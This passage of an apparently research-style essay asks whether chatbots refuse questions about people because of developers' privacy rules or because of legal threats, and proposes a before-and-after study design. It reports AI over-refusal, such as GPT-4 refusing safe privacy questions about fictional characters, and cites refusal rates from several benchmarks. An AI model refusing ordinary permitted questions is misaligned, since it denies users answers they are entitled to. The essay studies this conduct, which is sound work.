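The strongest alternative to the legal-threat explanation is that models follow their developers' written rules about personal information. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. Models could share more about public figures, such as a public official's office phone number, but not the official's personal number.

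Such a rule protects private people more than prominent ones, which is the opposite of what a theory based on the power to sue would predict. The two explanations differ most clearly on questions like these:

| Question about | If the developer responds to legal threats | If the model follows a privacy rule |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse's home address | Little reason to refuse | Refuses |
| A nurse's conviction from 30 years ago | Little reason to refuse | May well refuse |
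| A senator's recent conviction | Refuses if the senator's lawyer has written | Answers |
| A senator's voting record | Answers, unless a filter blocks the name | Answers |

GPT-4's results on XSTest suggest that caution about privacy can cause over-refusal by itself. The model refused 16 of the 250 safe questions outright, and 15 of those were privacy questions, including 13 about fictional characters. Fictional characters can't sue OpenAI or complain to a regulator, so the model was evidently reacting to the kind of information requested, whoever it was about. Röttger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have accepted such mistakes in exchange for stricter protection of real people's data.

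Privacy rules are partly tied to legal risk, since European regulators can fine companies over personal data. But unlike a response to one lawyer's letter, a rule that covers everyone protects a nurse even if she doesn't know that a chatbot discusses her.

If privacy rules and fear of lawsuits both cause refusals, comparing refusal rates for famous and obscure people could be misleading. Imagine that a privacy rule makes a chatbot refuse 30% of questions about private people's criminal records but only 5% of those about senators'. If fear of lawsuits then raises the rate for senators to 20%, the chatbot still refuses more often about private people. A researcher might conclude that senators get no special protection, even though legal threats quadrupled their refusal rate.

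### A before-and-after test

A better test would compare the same people before and after they threaten to sue, alongside similar people who don't. When a mayor's lawyer writes to OpenAI, her fame barely changes by the next day, and the same privacy rules still apply to her.

The main difficulty is measuring how chatbots responded before a dispute began. Researchers usually learn about a dispute only after the developer has had time to respond. They could question chatbots every month about thousands of people and wait for some of those people to complain, but this might take a long time because there had been only nine US defamation claims over AI output by June 2026.

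It would be more practical to work with law firms and privacy groups that already represent people with complaints:

1. The firm tells the researchers about a client before it writes to the developer.
2. The researchers find similar people about whom the chatbot makes similar errors, but who haven't threatened to sue.
3. They ask the chatbot the same questions about everyone, many times and in several wordings. Some questions are harmless, such as where the person works, and others concern crimes or lawsuits.
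4. The firm sends its letter.
5. The researchers repeat the questions after a week, a month and six months, using both the public chatbot and the API.

The similar people should match the client in profession, country and fame. To grade fame, the researchers could use the method in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which divides subjects into those with fewer than 1,000 monthly Wikipedia page views, those with more than 100,000, and those in between. Most private people have no Wikipedia page, so the researchers would need another measure for them, such as the number of news articles that name them.

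The table shows how the results might look. All the figures are invented.

| Answers | Complainants: before → after | Similar people: before → after | Estimated effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refused | 4% → 14% | 4% → 6% | +8 points |
| False | 10% → 3% | 10% → 8% | −5 points |
| Correct | 86% → 83% | 86% → 86% | −3 points |

Refusals rose by 10 percentage points for the complainants and by 2 points for the others. If both groups would have followed the same trend without the legal threats, the threats caused the remaining 8 points. The same subtraction gives a fall of 5 points for false answers and 3 points for correct answers.

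On balance, five of the eight extra refusals per 100 questions replaced false answers, and three replaced correct ones. Counting only refusals would therefore make the developer's response look worse than it was. If false answers had fallen by 5 points with no increase in refusals, the letters would have led to corrections, which most complainants say they want.

The same average can also come from very different patterns of refusal. Suppose researchers ask 20 questions about each of 50 complainants. An eight-point rise in the refusal rate is 80 extra refusals out of 1,000 answers. The developer could have become slightly more cautious about all 50 people, or blocked about four of them completely and ignored the other 46. The second pattern would look much more like the name blocks of 2023. It would also mean that the result depended on only about four people, so the researchers shouldn't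 treat the 1,000 answers as independent evidence.

The researchers would then compare complainants to test for uneven protection. If a nurse and a senator send equally specific letters about equally serious falsehoods and only the senator gets a correction or a block, power affects protection even among people who complain. If both get the same response, the remaining inequality is in who finds the error and can get a lawyer to write about it.

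### What could distort the result

Model updates are the most obvious problem. *RefusalBench* put the same biology questions to three successive versions of Claude Opus, and the last version added 23 refusals without reversing any earlier ones. In *GlobeBench*, refusals fell from 80% for Claude Fable 5 to 41% for Fable 5.1. The comparison group removes the effect of an update that changes answers about everyone equally, but not of one that mostly affects people who have been in the news, since complainants are more likely to be among them.

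The researchers could watch for model updates by regularly repeating some questions unrelated to the dispute. *BioTIER* (2026) did something similar, testing four models in May and rerunning its prompts on them in July.

Publicity is harder to control for. When a well-known person threatens to sue, journalists write articles explaining that the chatbot's claim was false. A chatbot that searches the web may find those articles and start giving the right answer, even if the developer has changed nothing. It could also repeat the accusation from the articles without the correction. Publicity might also lead the developer to block a name to avoid embarrassment, as OpenAI may have done with Jonathan Turley, who complained in public but never threatened to sue. A third group of people like Turley would help separate the effect of the legal threat from the effect of the publicity.

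Answers may also improve after a complaint by chance. If a chatbot invents a conviction in one answer out of 50, the people who see that answer are the ones who complain, and the next few answers will probably be fine whether or not the developer acts. Asking each question many times before any complaint reduces the risk of mistaking this improvement for a response to the legal threat.

Choosing the dates of legal letters at random would help show whether the letters cause refusals. A privacy group with 100 clients could randomly pick 50 and send their letters to an AI developer in March, then send the other 50 in April. During March, the only systematic difference between the two halves would be whether the developer had received a letter about them. The clients would have to agree to a possible delay, and anyone in urgent danger, such as a person about to lose a job, should be left out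 of the experiment.

A comparison can also miss a real effect. Some people in the comparison group may have complained privately, and the developer may have blocked answers about them too. The developer may also respond to one mayor's letter by improving the model's answers about every mayor. Refusals and errors would then change equally in both groups, and the estimated effect would be zero even though the letter had a wider effect than usual.

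Small details of a question can affect refusals more than the person it names. In one task in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a gamble and a sure option. It refused in 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Scoring software can also miscount refusals. In the *Door-in-the-Face* study, software that looks for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but a closer reading of the answers gave 20.9%. Röttger and colleagues found that such software counted one answer as a refusal because it began by saying sorry about the user's dead hamster.

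A developer could run a simpler version of this test with much less effort, because it knows who complained and when, which names its filters block, and when each model changed. It can also rerun old models that the public can no longer use. The developer could report how often a complaint led to a correction, a block or nothing, and how those outcomes differed between complainants with and without lawyers.
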